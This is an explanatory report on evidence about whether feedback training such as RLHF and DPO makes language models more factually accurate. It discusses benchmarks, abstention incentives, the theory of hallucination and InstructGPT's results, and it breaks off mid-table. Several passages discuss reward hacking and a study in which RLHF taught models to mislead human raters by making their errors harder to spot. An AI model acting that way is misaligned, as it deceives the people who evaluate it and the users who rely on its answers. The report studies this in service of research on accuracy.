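# Evidence that feedback training improves factual accuracy and truthfulness

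## Feedback training and the ways factual accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually train one in two broad stages. They first train it to continue an enormous body of text, then adjust it according to judgments of its answers. These judgments may come from a person, another model or a fact-checking program. Feedback training refers to this second stage and includes any training that adjusts a model using scores or comparisons of its own or other models' answers.

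Researchers disagree about what feedback training does to accuracy. Evaluators can reward only what looks correct to them, so a model can win approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found mostly that mistakes became harder to spot. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and gave human raters three minutes to judge each answer. In one of their set-ups, approval rose by 6 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, got a very different result with models of about the same size. They rewarded whichever answer had the larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia, and one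 of their models ended up making fewer than a third as many wrong claims per biography. Both results can be true because the two teams rewarded and measured different things, so the training methods and tests need explaining before the numbers can be compared.

### From pretraining to feedback

In pretraining, the model learns to give high probability to whatever text comes next in its training data. This favors true statements only to the extent that the data are true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers on the subject.

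The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. It then answers questions instead of continuing their text. Feedback training usually starts from this model.

Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and have an evaluator pick the better one. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the evaluator's choice. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means the evaluator picks the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The reward model ranks two answers even when both are false, so a high score does not show that an answer is true.

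Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to maximise that score, minus a penalty for drifting from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π_θ the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the SFT model and r_φ the reward model. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of π_θ have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers like the SFT model's, and its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. Without the penalty, training tends towards reward hacking, in which the model gets higher scores in ways the designers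 did not want. The weight needs tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) got poor human ratings with β at 0 and at 2, and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. The penalty does not depend on whether answers are accurate, so it slows improvements in accuracy as well as declines.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around, so that the reward becomes a ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when an evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a loss that needs nothing but the pairs:

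$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and s(y) is the part of an answer's reward that remains after the shared term cancels. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs. Reducing the loss makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest steps on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The model learns whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones, which is tone if the evaluator sorted the pairs by tone. If a fact-checker sorted them by errors, the differences it learns may include being shorter.

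DPO normally works offline, from a fixed collection of pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and the evaluator scores them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a common version in which the model writes several answers to one prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. They first had to cut the time for fact-checking an answer from two minutes to under five seconds, because training needs the scores as it runs. Online scoring keeps the feedback relevant to the model's current behaviour, but it also gives the model many more chances to find answers whose flaws the evaluator misses.

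### Truthfulness, honesty and four quantities

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A sincere mistake is therefore honest but untruthful. Ouyang and colleagues chose to measure truthfulness because they had no way to infer a model's beliefs.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, attempted to measure honesty. They took a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, then compared these with its answers in situations that gave it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, training computation correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Whether consistent answers amount to belief is debatable, but the difference between these correlations is large enough that a gain on a factual test should count as evidence about truthfulness,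 not honesty.

A system that never states anything is perfectly truthful and honest, so scores for truthfulness or honesty are of little use without a measure of how much the system tells its users. Factual precision is the share of claims in an answer that are correct. Detail level is the number of correct claims in the answer, which differs from its length because false claims also make an answer longer. Abstention is declining to answer or replying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. Confidence can be a percentage that the model states, or how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question many times. Calibration and accuracy need not improve together. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes training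 after the pretraining stage as lowering hallucination rates while making calibration somewhat worse.

### How the tests count

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest GPT-3 model answered seven years of bad luck. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful. Informativeness is scored separately. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human participant. Truthfulness alone is therefore a poor summary, and reports of a gain on this test should include the combined figure. Either human judges or a model fine-tuned to imitate them score the answers. The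 fine-tuned model matched the judges' verdicts on 90–96% of answers from models it had not seen. A multiple-choice version compares the probabilities that a model gives to ready-made true and false answers, so it cannot measure abstention. The test covers popular falsehoods, so a better score is weak evidence that a model is more accurate about obscure dates or drug doses.

Closed-domain hallucination ratings apply to tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input. Ouyang and colleagues had raters mark yes or no for whether an answer contained invented material, so an answer with one invention received the same mark as an answer with ten. A true fact also counted as a hallucination if it was not in the input.

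Long answers mix true and false claims, so the standard method is to check each claim separately. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split model-written biographies into statements containing one piece of information each and checked every statement against Wikipedia. FActScore is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts the model answered. The score excludes declined prompts and gives no credit for detail. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same, although GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined slightly less often. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score. Their automatic version came within two points of the human average but was less reliable on single claims. Errors on single claims matter more when the checker supplies the training signal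 than when it only compares finished models.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) introduces a metric, VeriScore, that extracts only verifiable claims, ignoring advice, opinion and fiction, and checks them against Google results instead of Wikipedia. The metric also gives credit for detail. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and a recall term, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K (typical for that kind of prompt) and capped at 1. If K is 20, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has perfect precision but recall of only 0.5, and scores 0.67. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.89. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

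VeriScore, however, labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so an unsupported claim may still be true. In a study by Song and colleagues, people checked 320 claims against the search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive, so most of what VeriScore would count as hallucination in that sample was inconclusive. A model could improve its score by choosing facts that are easy to look up.

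Short-answer tests are simpler, but their grading rules still differ. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions with a single answer each. An automatic grader marks every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The original rules mark a reply incorrect if it names the right person and then hedges with a wrong one. The revised rules in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) mark a reply not attempted if it offers several candidates without settling on one, so the same hedging can count as an error on one test and an abstention on the other.

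The gap between two models' error rates on the same set of answers depends heavily on the denominator. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly, and declined 35.0%. Claude's error rate is 25 percentage points lower as a share of all questions, but only about 6 points lower as a share of the questions each model attempted (56% against 61%). *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, which makes the gap 48 points (51% against 98%). GPT-4o is ahead on plain accuracy because that measure gives no credit for declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading is a large part of why models keep guessing.

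### Three routes to the same precision

A fall in the hallucination rate can come from more correct claims, fewer wrong claims or more abstention. An invented example shows how little the rate alone gives away. Suppose a model writes 20 short biographies, ten of famous people and ten of obscure ones, with 120 correct claims and 80 wrong ones in total. Its precision is 60%. Three different rounds of feedback training each bring it to 75%, pooling all claims:

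| Model | Biographies written | Declined | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Adds correct claims | 20 | 0 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| Drops wrong claims | 20 | 0 | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Declines the obscure people | 10 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 75% |

The model that adds correct claims is twice as informative, but its readers see as many false claims as before. The model that drops wrong claims makes half as many false claims and keeps all its correct ones. The model that declines still writes the same ten biographies of famous people, but it omits the 50 wrong and 30 correct claims it used to make about everyone else. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong claim harms the reader. Real training usually combines these changes. Correcting a birth year, for instance, removes a wrong claim and adds a correct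 one.

In tests by Tian and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama-1 model averaged 13.8 correct and 12.2 wrong claims per biography. After training on feedback based on Wikipedia, it averaged 14.8 correct and 3.8 wrong. After training on feedback based on its own consistency, with no outside reference, it averaged 10.6 correct and 2.9 wrong. The two kinds of feedback gave similar precision, 81% and 78%, but the consistency-trained model achieved this partly by making fewer claims, including fewer correct ones.

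### Which comparison isolates feedback

Measuring the effect of feedback training requires comparing the same model immediately before and after the feedback step, on the same prompts. This usually means comparing the SFT model with the feedback-trained model. A comparison between the raw pretrained model and the finished product also includes the effects of SFT, which trains the model to imitate good answers. For example, InstructGPT's drop in closed-domain hallucinations from 41% to 21% is measured from raw GPT-3. Comparing two companies' chatbots is even worse, because their data, size and instructions also differ.

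Chen and colleagues built their SFT examples by having the model write ten answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest precision under VeriScore. Feedback from VeriScore had therefore already shaped the model before reinforcement learning began, so a comparison with the SFT baseline leaves out part of the feedback's effect.

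## When feedback should make answers more accurate: the theoretical argument

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote, while feedback training scores answers that the model generated. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) argued that this difference matters for factual accuracy because the right behaviour depends on what the model has learned, which the person writing an example answer cannot see.

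### Why imitation can teach guessing

Schulman describes a pretrained model as already containing facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to use them. The technology news site The Decoder reported two examples from his talk. One training question asks for the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to answer questions from what it has. Another asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pretraining data never covered the film, the model can't connect the correct answer, "Solo", to anything it has learned, so the example teaches it to make up specific names when answering other questions. Training on wrong answers can instead teach a model to withhold facts it has.

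More careful writers would not solve this, since they do not know which facts the model has learned. Having a stronger model write the answers would not solve it either. Schulman predicted that small models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more often, because those answers include facts the small models have not learned.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical version of the argument. When a training example is about something unfamiliar, the model can't work out the right answer, but it can reduce its loss by matching the kind of answer that unfamiliar examples usually have. It then gives the same "blind guess" when users ask about unfamiliar things. Imitation can therefore teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should, if the unfamiliar training examples have that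 as their answer. To identify the unfamiliar examples, Kang and colleagues had to sample 12 answers to each trivia question and count the wrong ones, which is already a way of scoring the model's own answers.

Feedback training does this sorting as it runs. A guess about a film the model doesn't know is usually wrong and scores badly, so the model becomes less likely to guess on similar questions, while confident answers about familiar films keep scoring well. This works only if the model's internal state differs between familiar and unfamiliar films, and Schulman thought that it does, at least for simple questions. In the talk's recipe, fine-tuning teaches the model behaviours such as hedging, challenging a false premise or admitting an error, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to use them.

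### Why feedback adds little knowledge

A score carries far less information than a written answer. Suppose a model hasn't learned someone's birthday. Each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a bad score rules out only one date. If training samples ten answers, the chance that any is right is below 3%, and if all ten are equally wrong, their scores give no reason to prefer one over another. Even a correct guess teaches the model only one birthday. A tendency to decline questions about obscure people's birthdays is much easier to learn, and it applies to all such questions.

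Feedback can still improve accuracy on questions the model already answers correctly some of the time. If it names Canberra as Australia's capital in six attempts out of ten and Sydney in the other four, training can raise the correct answers to ten out of ten. Popular misconceptions are similar, because the pretraining data often contain both the myth and its correction.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most of the progress that models without search tools have made on factual questions has come from encoding more facts, and little from better awareness of what they don't know. If so, an old model and its successor differ mostly in knowledge, and comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

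### The guessing threshold

How often a model should decline depends on the scoring. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost *c*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering beats declining when

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With *c* = 0 the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. With *c* = 1 the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *c* = 3 only if it is more than 75% likely.

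An invented example shows what this does to a model's answers. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 40 of them its answer has a 95% chance of being right, on 30 it has a 60% chance, and on the last 30 it has a 10% chance. If it follows the threshold exactly, the expected results are:

| Penalty *c* | Answers only above | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 41 | 0 | 59% |
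| 1 | 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removes 27 wrong answers and 3 correct ones, a trade most users would welcome. Raising it from 1 to 3 removes 12 more wrong answers and 18 more correct ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

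Only the gaps between the rewards matter, so the general threshold for answering is (abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong). Kang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on Llama 2 7B, where a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the threshold was zero, and the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, the threshold was 60%, and the model increasingly abstained. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the abstention reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

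This argument assumes that the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it should answer every question when the penalty is *c* = 1 and none when *c* = 3, and no penalty would make it decline only the questions it would get wrong.

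Separation is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. Published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They conjecture that models may never separate truth from error perfectly. If feedback can improve the separation, abstaining will lose fewer correct answers, but a higher penalty for wrong answers will not improve the separation by itself.

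### Why hallucinations survive training

Kalai and colleagues (2025) first prove that pretraining produces errors even when every training document is true. They then use the case of *c* = 0 to explain why models still guess after all their training.

The proof turns a language model into a classifier. Any model gives each statement a probability, so one can label statements above some cutoff valid and the rest errors. The test for this classifier is an even mix of valid statements from the training distribution and randomly chosen errors. If it often mislabels them, the model must also generate errors:

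$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong and err_class is the classifier's error rate. The ratio |V|/|E| compares the number of valid statements with the number of possible errors, and it is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to everything above the cutoff. The classifier rarely fails on spelling because spelling follows patterns, which birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the bound implies that the pretrained model gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

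An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala used a narrower definition of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it counted a statement as a fact only if the statement appeared in the distribution of training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something true that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 proof allows any division of statements into valid ones and errors.

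For feedback training, δ is the important term. Pretraining keeps it close to zero, so the bound applies in full. Later training can make δ large, for instance by teaching the model to decline whenever it is unsure, and the bound then allows a very low error rate. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Their theorem gives a reason to expect feedback training to reduce errors.

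They blame benchmarks for the errors that remain. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model decline more often looks worse. OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but the newer one scores higher under any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer. With a penalty of one point (*c* = 1), the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

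They propose keeping the existing benchmarks and stating the penalty for errors in each question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using SimpleQA and four leading models. They also added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score with one point off per error from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question stated that penalty, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly, from 71% to 73%. The experiment, which involved no training, shows that scoring rules affect which methods look worthwhile, but leaves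 open how far new rules would change the models that developers build.

*Paper close reading: why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 commentary on the opening pages of the 2025 paper, asks why leading models hallucinate less than they used to if benchmarks reward guessing and those models' benchmark scores have kept rising. This is a good objection to the idea that benchmarks alone determine how much models hallucinate. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, so developers evidently respond to other pressures too. The objection is less effective against the weaker claim that benchmarks slow progress, and the 2026 paper accepts that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. That paper also concedes that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well when penalties are stated may not do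 so on ordinary questions.

The commentary's other objection is that the paper seems to confuse gaps in the model's knowledge with gaps in the grader's. A model may have the right answer and still learn to give a wrong one because the grader prefers it. No choice of *c* prevents this, because the penalty applies only to errors the grader catches.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose an evaluator accepts true answers at rate *t* and false answers at rate *f*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being true, then

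$$\text{approval}=p\,t+(1-p)\,f=f+p\,(t-f).$$

If an evaluator accepts a fraction *t* of true answers and a fraction *f* of false ones, approval rises with accuracy at a rate of *t* − *f*. An evaluator who accepts both equally often provides no signal about accuracy.

In a hypothetical case, the model can answer in a plain style (A) or a polished one (B). The polished answers are true less often, but their mistakes are harder to see.

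| Answer | True | *t* | *f* | Approval | Approval if checking cuts *f* to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 60% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| B, polished | 45% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Training on the first set of judgments favours B and makes the model less accurate. With better checking, the same training favours A.

Most of the harm here comes from the evaluator accepting polished false answers more readily than plain ones. If it accepted 70% of false answers in both styles, A would still win, 0.82 to 0.81. If *f* stays at 0.30 for plain answers, B wins once the evaluator accepts more than about 42% of polished false answers. Checking claims against a source helps because the evaluator catches more errors and its verdict depends less on style.

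Style probably affects how answers are rated. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that reward models learn a preference for confident, fluent answers from the people who supplied the comparisons, and that models acting as judges often approve fluent falsehoods. Schulman similarly said in the talk that human approval follows "what's convincing, what sounds right".

The same setup shows when an evaluator teaches a model to guess. If the evaluator approves of "I don't know" at rate *a*, the model earns more approval by answering whenever its chance of being right is above (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). Suppose *a* is 0.4. For plain answers with *f* at 0.30, this threshold is 17%, and better checking raises it to about 38%. For polished answers with *f* at 0.70, even an answer certain to be wrong earns more approval than "I don't know", so the model should never decline to answer.

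Schulman also raised the problem that a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much. In a reward model, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably evaluators prefer one to the other. Evaluators may prefer a refusal to a wrong film title as reliably as they prefer a refusal to a wrong drug dose, though the wrong dose should carry a much larger penalty.

### Why harder optimisation makes small errors matter

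The rates *t* and *f* describe the evaluator on a particular set of answers, and training changes the answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted far more of the wrong answers after training than before. Selecting answers by score can be enough to cause this. Suppose 1% of the answers a model might write are falsehoods that the evaluator scores above everything else. If the model writes ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will keep such a falsehood about 10% of the time. With 100 answers the figure is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%, so an evaluator that looked 99% reliable at the start is now wrong almost every time. For the same reason, scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low, as Kang and colleagues found with reward models that judged factual accuracy.

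Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stood in for the people and supplied the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which the team trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

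$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors come to outweigh that gain. Best-of-*n* means sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the peak score and the *d* at which it occurs.

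Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference, but using four times as much new data improved the result substantially. There is still no simple rule for how much data is enough, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for dataset size. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

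The fall in true quality requires evaluator errors that are unusually large for some answers, and optimisation tends to find those answers. Random noise in the scores would not explain it. If true quality and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of a measured gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, that share is 80%, and true quality keeps rising however hard one optimises.

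DPO has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Both studies show that training a model to satisfy an imperfect judge eventually lowers its scores from a better one. This is a reason to expect accuracy to fall too, but neither study measured it.

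### Predictions that experiments can test

- Changing only the evaluator should change the result. Training on judgments that someone has checked against sources should raise factual precision, while training on quick impressions may raise approval alone.
- Most of the gain should come from fewer wrong claims and more abstention. More correct claims should appear mainly on questions that the model already answers correctly some of the time.
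- Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model does not know should increase false statements, which researchers can test by varying how familiar the facts are.
- A larger gap between the rewards for abstaining and for being wrong should reduce errors and usually some correct answers too, a trade-off that methods such as TruthRL, which rewards abstention over error, try to improve.
- As training continues against a fixed evaluator, accuracy should rise and then may fall, with a later and higher peak for a better evaluator.
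- An evaluator's error rate on the trained model's answers should exceed its error rate on the original model's answers, so a check done only before training will make the evaluator look too reliable.

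## Models before and after general training on human preferences

In the early studies of feedback training, raters chose the answer they thought was better overall and researchers measured accuracy afterwards, so any gain in accuracy was a by-product. These studies test whether training on ordinary human preferences makes a model more or less accurate. They provide little evidence about what feedback can do when accuracy is the goal.

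### Summaries that raters could check

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in about 35 words. They first fine-tuned each model on summaries that the posters had written, then applied RLHF using about 65,000 comparisons that paid raters made between pairs of summaries. People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

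Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. A summary with even one small detail that wasn't in the post could get at most 5 for accuracy, and one with a substantial invention got about 4. The feedback-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four scales and gained the most in coverage. They also wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of raters' preference for the larger feedback-trained model over its supervised counterpart. Length is less likely to explain the higher accuracy scores, because a longer summary has more room for unsupported details.

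The conditions made raters unusually likely to prefer accurate summaries. Raters could check each summary against the original post, which was short. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions and dismissed the weakest. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The reward model also learned to penalize some factual errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

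Raters still sometimes chose coverage over accuracy, and they were told to weigh accuracy less than clarity or capturing the essence of the post. In one example, a woman wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was entirely accurate but left out most of her situation. Four of seven raters chose the inaccurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often raters make it.

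The supervised baseline was also at a disadvantage because it imitated summaries written by Reddit users, while the feedback came from thousands of hours of supervised, paid work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have the same raters write an equivalent set of good summaries, so some of the gain may come from better human data rather than from feedback itself. On the other hand, existing summaries can be poor training data. The team examined 20 news articles for which raters strongly preferred the first three sentences to the published summary, and ten of those summaries contained information that wasn't in the article. A model trained to imitate such summaries learns to add unsupported information, which raters who have the article can mark down.

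### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well applicants recognised sensitive content. Training had three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning used the contractors' example answers to about 13,000 prompts.
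2. The reward model learned from the contractors' rankings of between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, with no further human judgments.

The team did this with models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone made the models worse at several standard language tests, so the team kept training the final version, InstructGPT, on ordinary pretraining text during the third step. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

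Few of the prompts tested facts directly. Nearly half asked for writing and another 11% for brainstorming, while 12% were open questions and about 7% asked for a summary or an answer from a supplied text. The contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore shows how accuracy changes when raters put helpfulness first during training. A contractor who noticed that the model had invented a useful-sounding detail could still rank the answer highly without breaking the instructions.

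### Did the feedback step reduce hallucination?

InstructGPT's best-known accuracy result, a fall in closed-domain hallucination from 41% to 21%, compares it with raw GPT-3 rather than with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Critics have argued that the feedback step made hallucination worse than it was after SFT. Chart values in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 blog post announcing the models, support them. With all three model sizes combined, GPT-3 hallucinated in 41.4% of closed-domain answers, the SFT model in 7.8% and InstructGPT in 17.2%. It is unclear why the last figure differs from the paper's 21%, but OpenAI noted that its customers were using updated models with a slightly different training method, which might explain the difference. Either InstructGPT figure is more than double the SFT model's.

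So the halving came from imitation. On this measure, the feedback step increased hallucination, so the halving is not evidence that RLHF reduces it.

It is harder to tell how much harm the feedback step did, because reinforcement learning did not start from the SFT model in the chart. Ouyang and colleagues trained that SFT baseline for 16 passes over the example answers, but they started reinforcement learning from a model trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. If that starting model hallucinated more than 7.8% of the time, the feedback step added less hallucination than the chart suggests, and may even have reduced it. The team also chose the final SFT baseline by its reward-model score, so human preferences had already influenced it.

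Answer length could also explain some of the increase. Contractors mark a whole answer as either containing an invention or not, so longer answers are more likely to be marked. If 2% of a model's claims were inventions regardless of answer length, contractors would mark about 8% of answers with four claims and about 17% of answers with nine. Counting the claims in each answer would show whether this happened.

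Results on two reading tests were mixed. In both, the model answers questions about a supplied passage and is scored on how much its words overlap with a reference answer. On QuAC, the largest SFT model scored 45.2 and InstructGPT 41.6. On SQuADv2, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, the SFT model scored 57.7 and InstructGPT 59.9. Feedback probably didn't badly damage the model's ability to stick to a text, because that should have lowered both scores.

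This is consistent with Schulman's argument that imitation teaches guessing. His argument was about facts the model has to recall. In a closed-domain task the facts are in the prompt, so the model can learn from an example answer to copy from its source without having to state anything it doesn't know.

### InstructGPT on TruthfulQA

The feedback step looks much better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The InstructGPT paper says in its introduction that its models give truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In its results section, it calls the improvements "small but significant" and adds that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3. The gain varied greatly with model size and prompt wording, so these statements conflict less than they seem to.

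An appendix gives the scores separately, as judged by automatic graders. For the largest models, they divide the answers as follows:

| Model | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | Not truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | | | |
| GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| Feedback, no pretraining text | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
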